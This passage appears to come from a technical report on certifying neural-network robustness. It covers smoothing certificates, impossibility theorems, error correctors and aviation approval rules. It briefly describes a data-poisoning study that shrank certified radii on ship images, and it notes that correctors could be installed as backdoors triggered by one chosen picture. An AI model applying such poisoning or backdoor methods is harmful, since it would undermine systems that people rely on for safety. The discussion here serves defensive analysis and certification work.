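They also warn that a certificate may measure distance differently from the attacks people study. Many researchers study attackers who may change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3 per cent. The lift picture's certificate covers such an attacker only up to 2.1 per cent, though its value of 1.16 may seem large. Anyone who reads "certified robust" without asking which distance the certificate uses could easily miss this.

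Cullen and colleagues agree in principle that some protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead people to drop other safeguards. In their view, a failure to certify an input is the most dependable information a certification method now gives about it. That seems too pessimistic about certified accuracy measured on good test data, but it is a sensible rule for interpreting a single certificate from a system in service.

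### Certificates after poisoning

Training data affects the size of the certificates. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, altered CIFAR-10 training pictures of ships too slightly for a person to notice and left the labels correct. They then trained classifiers with three methods designed for smoothing and measured the average certified radius on unaltered test pictures of ships, counting misclassified pictures as zero.

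| Training method (σ = 0.25) | Radius, clean training data | Radius, poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy training pictures | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| MACER, which maximises the certified radius | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples | 0.50 | 0.27 |

With the first method, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on ships also fell, from 86 to 27 per cent. Poison made for one training method also worked against the others. Earlier poisons, designed to ruin ordinary training, had little effect on classifiers trained for smoothing, so a developer might have thought that training for smoothing protected against poisoning.

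The poisoning shrank the certificates but did not make any of them false. A developer with trustworthy test pictures would see the damage by measuring ships separately. An average over all ten classes would hide much of it, as with the medical benchmarks, and a developer with no clean model for comparison might conclude that ships are hard to classify. Certified defences against poisoning exist. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes one that uses a form of smoothing, but it deals with wrong labels, and the labels here were right.

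### The case for small guarantees

Mangal and colleagues think certification is worthwhile despite the objections. The "ℓp" in their title stands for a family of distance measures that includes the Euclidean one. They concede that real attackers do not keep within limits on these distances, that few attackers control every pixel, and that industry has not widely adopted certified defences. Their main argument is that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. If an invisible change to a picture can switch the network's output from "occupied" to "clear", the network must be relying on something unrelated to whether the doorway is occupied, and it should not control the door, whatever else it can do.

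Proponents of certificates also value them for ending an arms race between attacks and defences. Researchers have proposed many defences that stopped every known attack, but others then broke them with new attacks. A certificate covers every alteration within its radius, including those produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A theorem about certified accuracy addresses the problem of correct labels. If a classifier labels a test image correctly and certifies it to radius ε, an attacker limited to ε cannot change that label. The share of such images is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that limit. The theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that no change of size ε alters what the picture shows. Both assumptions seem safe for pictures of doorways and an ε of 1. The expected accuracy must also be for images from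 the same source as the test images, a condition that Hoeffding's bound shares.

This removes much of the apparent disagreement. Cullen and colleagues are right that one certificate cannot show that an individual answer can be trusted, and Mangal and colleagues are right that certified accuracy limits how often a bounded attacker can succeed. They still disagree about how useful that limit is when nothing forces attackers to stay within the bound.

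Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy and certified robustness need not conflict. If the classes are well separated, some function with a suitable Lipschitz constant classifies every input correctly and is easy to certify. The argument does not show that anyone can train such a function. Kai Hu and Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the paper, later built LipNeXt, whose accuracy on ImageNet is still far from this ideal.

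### Rotations, patches and changes of light

A lift camera in service is more likely to encounter a flickering lamp or a knock from a trolley than a calculated pattern of pixels. Smoothing can cover such changes if the noise takes the same form. Suppose the maker brightens or darkens each copy uniformly by adding one random number, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to all its colour values. If the network labels 99 per cent of the copies "occupied", the same formula gives a radius of 0.23. The answer then holds for any uniform change in brightness up to 23 per cent of the full range, as long as the program does not clip values at black and white. The pixel-by-pixel certificate allowed only 2.1 per cent. However, the new certificate does not protect against a change to a single pixel.

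Certifying against rotation works similarly, but uses random angles instead of random brightness and measures the radius in degrees. Mangal and colleagues use rotation as an example of a change that a simple ball of pixel distances does not capture, but that researchers can still describe with a bounded number. A computer has to blend neighbouring pixels when it rotates a picture, so two small rotations do not exactly match one large one, and the proof must allow for the difference. Linyi Li and colleagues did this in 2021 and certified about 30 per cent of ImageNet photographs against any rotation up to 30 degrees either way.

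Levine and Feizi defend against stickers and other patches by counting votes, much as they do in their defence against poisoning. The network labels the picture many times, each time seeing only a narrow vertical band. A picture 32 pixels wide gets 32 votes if the bands are four pixels wide, start at every column and wrap round at the edge. A patch five pixels wide can touch only eight of these bands. If the vote is 26 to 6, the patch could at worst make it 18 to 14, so the label stays the same wherever the patch is placed and whatever is printed on it.

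An attacker may also change more than one kind of input at once, such as a picture and its accompanying text, which some safety filters judge together. Separate certificates for picture and text do not cover this case. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a certificate that covers changes to both.

All these certificates require someone to write the change to the image as a formula. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a formula for whether two pictures show the same thing. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

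### A sentence for the safety case

For a single picture, the lift maker's engineer could write:

> The smoothed classifier assigns the label "occupied" to every picture within a Euclidean distance of 1.14 from this one, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the random sampling has overstated the distance.

That sentence is true even if the doorway was empty, and it concerns one moment in one lift. A safety case has to cover pictures that the camera has not taken yet, which calls for certified accuracy. Suppose the engineer collects 10,000 independent pictures from lifts in service, has people label them, and finds that the smoothed classifier labels 9,000 correctly with a radius of at least 0.5. Hoeffding's bound takes off 1.4 points, and rounding down leaves room for the few certificates that chance has made too large. The engineer may then write:

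> With 95 per cent confidence, the smoothed classifier will answer correctly or abstain on at least 88 per cent of pictures if an attacker can alter them by a distance of at most 0.5. This assumes that the pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, that the test labels are right, and that no alteration this small changes whether the doorway is occupied.

In the safety case, the certificate belongs under the hazard of interference or tampering with the camera's signal. It is not evidence of how the classifier handles a child in an unfamiliar coat, and it leaves up to 12 per cent of pictures to another safeguard, such as the old infrared beam.

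## A theorem on what test data cannot certify, and error correctors as a response

The lift engineer's claim about certified accuracy rests on 10,000 test pictures. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, proved that testing on any number of examples can fail to distinguish a fragile network from a stable one. For a large family of data distributions, one network makes no mistakes on the training or test data, yet for nearly half of those examples, almost any tiny random change flips its answer. Another network of the same design, with almost the same settings, also makes no mistakes and is stable around every example. Even the stable network may fail on a later, unchecked example.

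### Data on the corners of a cube

Suppose the lift's pictures had only two pixels, so that each picture is a point on a sheet of paper. On this sheet, a square sits inside a circle, with its four corners touching the circle. Half of all pictures show an occupied doorway, and these are split equally among the square's four corners. The other half show a clear doorway and lie on parts of the circle well outside the square.

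A network that outputs "occupied" inside the square and on its edge, and "clear" everywhere else, gets every picture right. But every occupied picture is on the boundary between the two outputs. A small random change keeps such a picture in the square only if both pixel values move inwards, which happens one time in four. Otherwise, the output changes to "clear".

With *n* pixel values, the square becomes an *n*-dimensional cube with 2*ⁿ* corners, and the answer stays the same only if all *n* values move inwards. At *n* = 20, a random change flips the answer in all but about one case in a million.

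The stable network uses a slightly larger cube. No picture lies in the gap between the two cubes, so both networks have the same perfect score, but the occupied pictures are now safely inside the boundary. The networks differ only in their biases, the constants that fix where the cube's faces lie. Shrinking all the weights and biases together leaves the cubes where they are, so the difference between the biases can be made as small as we like.

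### The formal statement

The theorem covers networks with at least two inputs, at least 2*n* units in the first hidden layer, ReLU or similar functions in the hidden layers, and a threshold that turns the final score into 0 or 1. Choose any ε between 0 and √*n* − 1. Examples with different labels must be at least a distance δ apart, where δ is positive and no more than ε/√*n*, so the task itself is unambiguous. There are then uncountably many distributions for which the following holds, given *M* training and test examples drawn independently:

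- **(i)** Some network *f* has zero loss on all *M* examples. For any *q* between 0 and ½, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*q*²*M*), at least (½ − *q*)*M* of the examples are unstable. This means that for every α between 0 and ε/2, some change no longer than α/√*n* flips the answer. A random change within that length flips it with probability at least 1 − 1/2*ⁿ*.
- **(ii)** Another network *g* with the same architecture also has zero loss, and no change of that length flips its answer on any of the examples.
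- **(iii)** On other distributions, *g* is accurate but fails just as *f* did. On others again, *g* is stable around all *M* examples with probability (1 − *k*/2*ⁿ*⁺¹)*ᴹ*, but has a probability of *k*/2*ⁿ*⁺¹ of being unstable on the next one.

If *M* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.1, the probability in part (i) is at least 1 − exp(−20), so the chance that fewer than 400 examples are unstable is at most about two in a billion. This is Hoeffding's bound again, here limiting how far the share of occupied pictures can fall below half. With 20 inputs, one random change flips all 400 answers at once with a probability of at least 99.96 per cent.

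In the last part of (iii), *k* is the number of corners that have moved outwards to the corners of the larger cube, and it can be anything from 1 to 2*ⁿ*. Each corner holds 1/2*ⁿ*⁺¹ of the probability. With 20 inputs and one moved corner, the next picture has about a 1 in 2.1 million chance of being the bad one. The probability that none of 10,000 checked pictures is the bad one is 99.5 per cent. A verifier could then correctly prove that *g* is stable around every picture in the collection.

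Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a developer would have to certify the network on a number of examples that grows exponentially with *n*. That is true for a single bad corner, but the risk from that corner also shrinks exponentially. If 100 corners had moved, the failure rate would be about one in 21,000, and 10,000 checks would still miss them all 62 per cent of the time. But by the rule of three, 63,000 clean checks would put a 95 per cent upper limit of about one in 21,000 on the failure rate, whatever the number of inputs, so the theorem agrees with the usual statistics here. A one-in-2.1-million failure could still matter to a maker with 10,000 lifts that each close their doors 500 times a day, because it would happen about twice a day across those lifts.

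### Small weights do not move the boundary

Keeping a network's weights small or limiting its Lipschitz constant, as developers often do to try to make it less sensitive, doesn't help here. *f* computes a score that is zero inside the cube and negative outside, and answers "occupied" if the score is at least zero. Dividing the weights by a thousand makes the score fall a thousand times more slowly outside the cube, but the score is still negative there, so the answer flips in exactly the same places.

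A certificate based on the Lipschitz constant would not wrongly approve *f*, because it requires a lead over the other answer and the lead at a corner is zero. It would also reject the stable network, whose score is zero there too.

A gap between the classes is not enough, for the same reason. The occupied and clear pictures are at least δ apart, but nothing in the loss requires the network to put its boundary in the middle of the gap.

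### How contrived the example is

The theorem assumes nothing about the data except the separation between classes, so the proof can use contrived distributions. Nobody has shown that real pictures lie on the corners of a cube that is also the network's boundary. The theorem shows that zero error does not guarantee stability in general, but it does not estimate how often networks with zero error are unstable in practice.

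The losses in the theorem also depend only on the final answer. Training usually compares the label with the score before the threshold is applied, because a bare threshold gives no direction in which to improve. A loss based on the score penalises an example on the boundary, so training can reduce the loss by moving the boundary away from it.

The fragile network would also be easy to detect. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that training on altered copies of the data might help, but warn that checking every point around every example could be overwhelming when *n* is large. For *f*, one noisy copy of each occupied picture would be enough, because almost every random change flips the answer.

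Real classifiers have the opposite weakness, according to experiments by several of the same researchers. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest calculated change that would make a network misclassify each image. They then tried 2,000 random changes, up to five or ten times that size, on each vulnerable image. The table gives results for test images. For the first three datasets, the networks chose between two classes at a time, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

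| Images | Accuracy | Vulnerable to a calculated change | Vulnerable images flipped by random changes up to 5 times as large | Up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German road signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes (ResNet50) | 70.8% | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |

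An image counted as flipped if any of the 2,000 random changes worked, so a single random change would almost never have flipped an image. A developer who tested these networks with random noise would have thought they were stable.

High-dimensional geometry explains much of this. If an image is a distance ε from a flat boundary and the noise is uniform within a ball of radius *r*, Sutton and colleagues prove that the noise crosses the boundary with probability at most

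½(1 − ε²/*r*²)^(*n*/2).

For a CIFAR-10 picture, with its 3,072 colour values, and noise of up to ten times ε, that chance is about one in ten million per attempt. The 2,000 attempts on each picture should therefore have flipped about one vulnerable picture in 5,000. They flipped two in five, so the boundaries of real networks cannot be flat at that range, and the geometric argument predicts the direction of the effect correctly but its size poorly.

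Sutton and colleagues also show why the theorem's network behaves so differently. In a model where the data reach the boundary, random noise continues to reveal the weakness however many dimensions there are, but with even a small gap between the data and the boundary, it almost never does so in high dimensions. Real images seem to lie close to the boundary but not on it.

They infer that methods which certify robustness by adding noise would need exponentially many samples. This applies to using noise to look for weaknesses in the original network. Randomized smoothing doesn't need to find noise that changes the network's output, because it certifies a different classifier, one that takes a vote of the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input.

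### Other impossibility results

Part (ii) offers some hope, since a stable network with the same architecture exists. But for other distributions, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) prove in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that every ReLU network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable on some of the data once the data set is large enough. Stable, accurate networks exist, but their size has to change with the data. Training a network of fixed size on adversarial examples cannot help, because the theorem holds however the network is trained.

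To guarantee even one unstable example, the theorem requires the number of examples to exceed a constant times P^(3/2), where P is found by adding one to the number of units in each hidden layer and multiplying the results. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 units, P^(3/2) is about 2 × 10¹⁵. Unless the constant is extremely small, no real data set for a network like that comes near the required size.

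The same paper proves that there are near-optimal networks for standard training problems that no algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, can compute with probability better than one half. The University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* describes a related result in which more training data would not help an algorithm find the good network.

Some results make assumptions about the data instead of the network. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, gives a simple example in which points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions and labelled by hemisphere. The squares of a point's *n* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*n*, and when *n* is large most points are near the equator. With 3,072 dimensions, at least 98 per cent of them are within 0.14 of it. A small change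 can therefore move nearly any point into the other hemisphere, which changes the answer of even a classifier that is always right. The argument is sound for data spread evenly over a sphere, but pictures of doorways are not spread that way, and a small change to the pixels does not turn a child in a doorway into an empty doorway.

### Small devices that flag errors

Bastounis and colleagues end their 2023 paper by calling for methods that correct AI systems continuously. Several of these researchers had been developing such methods for years. A corrector is a small program attached to an existing system. It uses the system's inputs, outputs or internal signals to detect likely errors, and then changes or withholds the affected answers.

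*Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) states that an ideal corrector should be simple, leave the system's existing skills undamaged, learn in one step, and allow later fixes that do not undo earlier ones. Retraining can fail every one of these requirements, since it is expensive and may introduce new mistakes. A corrector leaves the original system as it is, and engineers can add a second corrector to the output of the first.

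The simplest corrector is a flat cut through the space of the network's internal signals, with one recorded error on one side and the correct cases on the other. In two or three dimensions, a flat cut cannot separate a point in the middle of a cloud from the rest. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved that in high dimensions, with high probability, every point in a random sample can be separated from all the others by its own flat cut, even when the sample is exponentially large.

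Gorban and colleagues give a short geometric argument for one version. Suppose the lift's network misses a child, and let *x* be the list of its internal signals at that moment, centred and rescaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. Let *y* be the same list for any case, and let (*x*, *y*) be the sum of the products of matching entries in *x* and *y*. The corrector flags the case if (*x*, *y*) is greater than α(*x*, *x*), where α is a threshold between ½ and 1.

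It wrongly flags a particular correct case *y* only if *x* lies in a smaller ball, whose diameter runs from the centre to the point *y*/α. This smaller ball takes up at most 1/(2α)*ⁿ* of the whole. With α = 0.8, that is 39 per cent in two dimensions but only one part in 16 billion in 50 dimensions. If *x* is equally likely to be anywhere in the large ball, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of *N* correct cases is at most

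*N*/(2α)*ⁿ*.

In 50 dimensions, a single cut can therefore separate the missed child from 160 million correct cases with 99 per cent probability, but in ten dimensions the same guarantee covers only one correct case.

The proof needs no assumption about how the correct cases are arranged, and the error's distribution need not be uniform, as long as it is not too concentrated. But the guarantee depends on the dimension of the data. If a network has 500 internal signals that mostly rise and fall together, the guarantee for 500 dimensions does not apply.

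The theorem also assumes that somebody has already recorded the error. The corrector will probably not help when the network misses a different child, because a cut that excludes millions of other cases is likely to exclude the new error too. Correctors are more useful if errors cluster. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, extend the theorem to groups of errors and group similar ones before making the cuts. Their proof assumes that the signals vary independently, which is unlikely inside a trained network.

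Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, point out that the ability to correct a system also makes it possible to attack it. Someone who can install a device that reacts to one recorded error could also install a backdoor that reacts to a single chosen picture.

### A guarantee for abstaining

*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of high dimension. Its corrector accepts or rejects each answer, and when it rejects one, the system can abstain or pass the case to a person.

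The lift maker would start with labelled pictures that the network was not trained on, and pick out those it called "clear". A fixed formula turns the network's internal signals for each picture into one number, ideally lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The maker sets a threshold so that at least a chosen share of the recorded errors, say 95 per cent, falls at or below it. The corrector then rejects any answer of "clear" whose number is at or below the threshold, and the door stays open.

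Call the target Δ and the number of recorded errors *m*. The corrector rejects a new error with a probability of at least the largest value, over all ε between 0 and 1, of

(Δ − ε)(1 − 2 exp(−2*m*ε²)).

The second factor comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It resembles Hoeffding's bound but holds for all thresholds at once, so the maker can choose the threshold after looking at the data. With a target of 95 per cent, the guarantee is 84 per cent for 300 recorded errors and 91 per cent for 3,000. A similar formula bounds how often the corrector rejects a right answer.

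These guarantees hold for any data distribution and any number of dimensions. They require that new cases come from the same source as the corrector's data, that the examples are independent, and that the maker chose the network and the formula without using those examples.

### Roman pottery

Tyukin and colleagues tried the method on photographs of broken Roman pottery. Their network classified each fragment as one of five vessel forms. It was right on only about 42 per cent of 887 test photographs, and it called most fragments Form 37. The corrector rejected 730 of the network's answers. Of the 157 it accepted, 108 were right, or 69 per cent, but it also rejected about 70 per cent of the network's correct answers.

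The guarantee itself had mixed results:

| Network's answer | Recorded errors used | Guaranteed limit on errors accepted | Errors accepted in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 27 | 288 | 19% | 12% |
| Form 33 | 53 | 43% | 31% |
| Form 35 | 64 | 39% | 58% |
| Form 37 | 1,562 | 9% | 4% |
| Form 38 | 45 | 46% | 73% |

Two of the five forms exceeded the limit. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors in the test, 12 for Form 35 and 15 for Form 38. Chance could easily explain the Form 35 result. For Form 38, a result this bad would occur about 3 per cent of the time if the true rate were exactly at the limit.

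Another possible explanation is that the experiment broke one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the formula is chosen and the thresholds are set on separate data, but labelled photographs were scarce, so the team used the same ones for both. They acknowledge this, and tried to reduce the effect by using a simple formula with only 14 dimensions. The thresholds also do not quite match the published algorithm. On the data used to set it, the threshold for Form 38 should have let through at most 22 per cent of the errors, but the reported figure is 40 per cent. The experiment shows that abstaining can make a poor classifier's remaining answers more reliable, but it is not a fair test of the theorem.

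An extended version, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), adds bounds that still hold when some classes become more common, such as when more people use the lift at rush hour. If the pictures within a class change, the maker has to update the corrector. The paper also uses correctors to moderate the answers of large language models without retraining the models.

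More recent work shows that a corrector can introduce new errors. Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025), in *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples*, trained networks to recognise six of seven facial expressions, then added a corrector to recognise the seventh. Most correctors left nearly all the correct answers alone, but the one for happiness spoiled 12 per cent of the network's correct answers for sad faces, and the one for neutral faces did almost as much harm. These correctors used a more complicated learning method and had no guarantee.

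### Errors that nobody has recorded

The guarantees for correctors are compatible with the 2023 theorem because they are weaker than a guarantee of stability. They limit the average share of errors that a corrector misses on cases from the same source as its data, but they don't cover the effect of a small change to a particular picture.

The maker could not build a corrector for the theorem's fragile network, because the method needs recorded errors to set a threshold and the network makes none on examples from its own distribution. If the maker added pictures with camera noise, the network would get nearly all the occupied ones wrong, and a corrector could learn from those errors. But the maker would then also know that the network was fragile, and could replace it with the stable one.

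Rare failures, like the single bad corner, are harder to deal with. Suppose one error in a hundred involves a child in a wheelchair. A set of 300 recorded errors then has a 5 per cent chance of including no such case. Even if the set includes a few, the guarantee is only an average, so, like a test score, it can hide these cases.

The guarantee also does not hold against an attacker, who chooses pictures instead of drawing them at random. The algorithm sets the corrector's threshold at the exact value of one of the recorded errors. That error therefore lies on the corrector's decision boundary, just as the occupied pictures lay on the fragile network's boundary, and a slightly altered copy of it may get past the corrector.

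## Aviation's rules for approving machine learning

Test scores, proofs and robustness certificates each support a limited claim, and aviation regulators must decide which to require before a learned system may fly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual products and plans to generalise later. Both also take part in an industry committee that has been working on a joint standard since 2019, which was still a draft in early December 2026.

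### What the old standards could not cover

The committee belongs to SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aerospace. It began by looking for gaps in the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988 or, in Europe, ER-022, assesses whether those standards are compatible with how developers build machine learning.

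Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the equipment supplier Collins Aerospace, summarise aviation's concerns about machine learning in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Data replace many written requirements, which breaks the traceability from requirements to code. Gaps in the data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional tests are bad at finding. Designers and pilots may be unable to explain an output. The conventional equipment around the network must also handle outputs that are only probably right.

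In ordinary software, code that no test reaches can be a sign that a requirement was left out. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that neural networks lack this sign, so full test coverage does not reveal missing requirements or gaps in the training data.

The committee decided to leave the old standards in place, including DO-178C for software, and to add a layer for the learned part.

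### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls its own version of that layer learning assurance, which it defines as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and must cope with new and disturbed inputs. Such a requirement can allow some failures, unlike the rule that the lift's old door had to reverse within 0.2 seconds. A network may meet its requirement in 99 per cent of cases, and engineers then have to show that the aircraft is safe despite the other 1 per cent.

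Aviation engineers often draw a project as a V that runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W.

In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) worked through an example at the company Xwing, a camera that looks for other aircraft. They note that engineers can model every step of radar detection from physics but can't do the same for a camera, so they have to train a network and measure how well it does.

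The first step is to define the operational design domain. For the camera, that means listing the locations, weather, times of day, traffic, types of intruder and camera characteristics the system will encounter, and the proportions of each. The requirements follow from this list. Gariel and colleagues say one overall accuracy figure is not enough and would also set limits on missed aircraft and false alarms in particular situations. A network might be allowed to perform worse in rare, harmless conditions, but not when the intruder is close.

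EASA expects applicants to write requirements for their data, as they would for a part, and then verify the data against them. The requirements cover completeness, accuracy and correct labels. Gariel and colleagues want a separate certification dataset for the final test. Ideally an independent party would collect it, but it should at least come from different flights than the other data, because frames from the same flight are too similar.

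The hard part is showing that the data are complete. If the domain has six parameters with five settings each, there are 15,625 combinations. Ten pictures of each would take 156,250 pictures, and ten correct answers out of ten for one combination would show only that its error rate is probably below 26 per cent. EASA commissioned a two-year project to find better ways of judging datasets. The project's report, MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. No method the consortium tried could isolate even a few of these factors, and all the methods needed expert interpretation. This weakness matters because every statistical claim about the finished network depends on showing that the data are complete and representative.

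Developers train the network on the ground and freeze it before it flies. They must keep enough records to trace how they produced each version, from the raw data to the delivered model. EASA does not want applicants to rely on the training software as evidence. Applicants who do must qualify the software, which means showing that it is trustworthy.

The developer then verifies the trained model. Cofer distinguishes three properties. Generalisation concerns new inputs within the domain that fall between the training examples. Stability concerns small disturbances to a known input, and is the property that a robustness certificate covers. Robustness, in Cofer's use, concerns inputs near the edge of the domain, such as those from the last minutes of usable daylight.

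EASA asks for a quantified bound on generalisation, of the kind discussed with the sepsis alarm. Applicants need to choose the measure carefully. The MLEAP Consortium warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on these measures may do worse on new data.

Finally, the developer has to move the model onto the aircraft's computer, which is usually slower and may use different arithmetic. This deserves its own step because, as earlier examples show, the deployed network can differ from the verified one. EASA requires developers to document every conversion and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers can check this only after combining the software and hardware. If the developer later changes the computer, it must work out which evidence to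 produce again.

### How much authority the human keeps

EASA also sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. EASA (2026) described four levels to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically, under human oversight |
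| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

These levels are separate from the letters A to E that DO-178C uses to rate the worst effect of a malfunction. A Level 1 display that misled a pilot on final approach could do more harm than a Level 3 machine that sorts luggage. EASA therefore limits both the level and the letter. Its 2024 guidance covered Levels 1 and 2, and EASA said it would at first accept learned components only if nothing in them was rated A or B, the two most critical grades. Being a small part of a larger system also does not reduce the requirements on a network.

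Human oversight does not automatically make up for a poor network. The sepsis alarm, for example, had a human in the loop for every alert. EASA warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, a usable alert, a way to override the system and time to recover.

### A network that estimates the life of a bearing

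EASA tried out part of this scheme with Collins Aerospace in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), which reported in April 2023. They examined whether mathematical proof could count as evidence for some of the new objectives. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews on the ground would use the estimate to decide when to inspect or replace a bearing, so a mistake would not directly affect an aircraft in flight, but an estimate that was far too high could leave a worn bearing in service.

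The network reads a window of recent sensor measurements and returns a number. Collins put a set of these networks into the annual verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues describe the properties that go with them:

- **Stability.** If a few readings change slightly, the estimate should not change much. The competition problems alter between 2 and 16 inputs, by 5 to 40 per cent.
- **Monotonicity.** If the readings shift in a direction that means more wear, the estimate should not go up. The shifts here are 5 to 20 per cent.
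- **Expected range.** If the readings lie within given limits, the estimate must lie within given limits too.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) found it too hard to prove stability for every window of readings a bearing could produce. They replaced this global property with many local ones, each about the neighbourhood of one point in the test dataset. They wrote these as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verifier.

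The check had two stages. The first tried to prove each local property by calculating limits on the output, much as bound propagation does. Where the limits were too loose to prove the property, the second stage ran simulations to look for a violation. If the simulations found none, the engineer had only a test result for that point, not a proof.

So the proofs covered only neighbourhoods of test points. Statistical methods had to show that the data were good enough, and nothing proved that the network behaves well between the neighbourhoods. Kirov and colleagues left the error from this substitution to future work. The rule of three gives a rough estimate. If a network passed at all 1,000 independent test points, it would probably fail at fewer than 3 in 1,000 new points. But a thousand windows cut from the histories of ten bearings are not independent, so the true uncertainty would be much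 larger.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its main objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. That seems fair. Proof replaced a great many individual tests here, but people still had to judge whether the test points were the right ones.

Proof can also reveal unwanted behaviour. Cofer describes another analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

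### The joint standard

Aircraft makers sell worldwide and do not want to prove the same thing to each regulator separately. For software, they can avoid this by following DO-178C, which both the FAA and EASA accept. The SAE and EUROCAE committee wants both regulators to accept its new standard too. The standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, covers much the same steps as EASA's learning assurance.

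Progress has been slow. In August 2025, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited outside comments that same month, with a deadline in mid-September. The June date passed without publication, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting on 7 December. Supporting documents, including worked use cases, are due in June 2027.

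The first issue will cover only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and only up to Level C, the grade for software whose malfunction could cause a major failure but not a hazardous or catastrophic one. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is deferred to a second issue.

The standard also does not cover information security. This omission matters because the standard's data checks may catch careless labelling, but someone who deliberately poisons a dataset will try to produce data that pass them. A separate EUROCAE report on security is due at the end of 2026.

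### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes safety components of many regulated products. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lives. Makers must state the system's accuracy, and the measure they used, in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and makers can use backups to help achieve this. It must also resist outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour, including through data poisoning and adversarial examples.

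The article gives no numbers. For most products, technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a maker follows an officially recognised standard, authorities presume that the product meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them, unless someone shows otherwise. This "presumption of conformity" determines who has to prove what, but it adds no evidence about the product.

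The EU's AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. The presumption of conformity is in a part of the Act that does not apply directly to aircraft, but aviation has a counterpart, the "acceptable means of compliance", which is a published method that an applicant can follow to satisfy a rule. If EASA gave ED-324 that status, following the standard would satisfy the rules on the matters it covers. It would not satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, because the standard does not cover cybersecurity.

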